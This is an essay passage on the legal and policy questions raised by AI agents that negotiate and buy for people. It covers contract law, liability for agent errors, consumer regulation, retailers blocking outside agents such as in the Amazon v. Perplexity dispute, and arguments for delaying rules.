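Anthropic wrote in April that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". That is fair for duties of loyalty or competence, which no general law seems to impose on AI agents. But the question of whether software can bind its user to a deal is much older.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. A person who makes an error while dealing with a merchant's software can sometimes cancel the contract if the software gave no chance to correct the error. Whether this would cover an error by the person's own agent is uncertain.

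A case in Singapore shows how strictly a court can apply such a contract. In 2017 a trading company's software sold cryptocurrency on the Quoine exchange at about 250 times the market price, after a fault on the exchange had cut off its price data. The exchange reversed the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. Because both sides' programs followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the programmers had known, and found that they had not known of a mistake that would cancel the contracts. This reasoning may not apply to language models, whose programmers can't predict each offer.

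Loupia explains that under French law, by contrast, a representative can't go beyond the mandate, but the Civil Code describes a mandate between persons, and an AI agent isn't one. A human representative who exceeds an authorization can be liable for the damage, but software can't be, so someone else has to bear the loss. *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* lists the candidates as the organization that deployed the agent, the AI provider and the person who set its instructions, and leaves the question open. In practice the principal will probably bear the loss first and then have to recover it from the provider, whose terms of service may exclude such claims.

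Consumer regulators have been clearer about merchants' agents. In March 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do to consumers, just as they are for what their staff do. Since April 2025 the authority has been able to fine firms up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law without first going to court. These rules should help shoppers who are misled by a merchant's agent, but they do little for shoppers whose own agent agrees to a bad price without any deception.

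### May a seller refuse an outside agent?

Sellers already differ widely in how much they let AI agents do. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry, the owner of Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. Amazon blocks outside agents while building its own. In general, shops may make these business decisions for themselves.

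The main legal test so far is the lawsuit Amazon filed in November 2025 against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order barring the agent from accessing Amazon customers' accounts, on the view that a customer's permission doesn't replace Amazon's. An appeals court soon paused the order. Neither ruling settled whether a shop can lawfully exclude a customer's agent.

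Zach Shefska, the car-buying executive whom Kern interviewed, doesn't think every business should have to negotiate with every agent, since a seller may need to verify that an agent is authorized. But he argues that a dealer who gives a written price to a person should have a compelling operational or security reason to withhold it from that person's agent. His company, CarEdge, sells AI negotiation tools to car buyers and would gain from such a rule. The rule could still help the weaker side, because a buyer can't benefit from a strong agent that sellers refuse to deal with. Amazon's position also raises a competition question, since a large platform that admits only its own agent chooses which agent represents its customers.

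### The case for waiting

Madmon and Tennenholtz consider the objection that markets correct themselves and that rules can do more harm than good. Strict rules may discourage experiments and make products alike, and badly designed fairness rules can reduce everyone's gains. They reply that mediation isn't always needed, and that researchers should work out which conditions justify it, such as large differences in information or computing power.

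Early rules could also make correlated failures among bargaining agents more likely. If only a few large vendors can afford certification, more people will rely on the same models. If every vendor trains for the same test, different models may develop the same weaknesses. The evidence for particular standards is also thin, since most experiments used models that newer ones have replaced.

The case for waiting depends on the market correcting itself, which requires the losers to notice their losses. A dealer who refuses agents may lose customers to one who welcomes them, as Shefska expects. But someone whose agent regularly pays $2 too much sees only a completed purchase and has no reason to switch. Competition is therefore likely to correct agents that fail visibly, but much less likely to correct those that bargain slightly worse.

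Stocker and Lehr argue that nobody can reliably forecast the effects, so rules should be adaptable and rest on systems that measure bargaining outcomes. This requires records of each agent's limits, offers, failed negotiations and sales. Albayaydh and Zhao's checking program already logs every message, so requiring such records would probably cost less than certifying agents, and the requirement would be easier to reverse. The records would contain principals' reservation prices, so a marketplace that bargains on its own account should not hold them.
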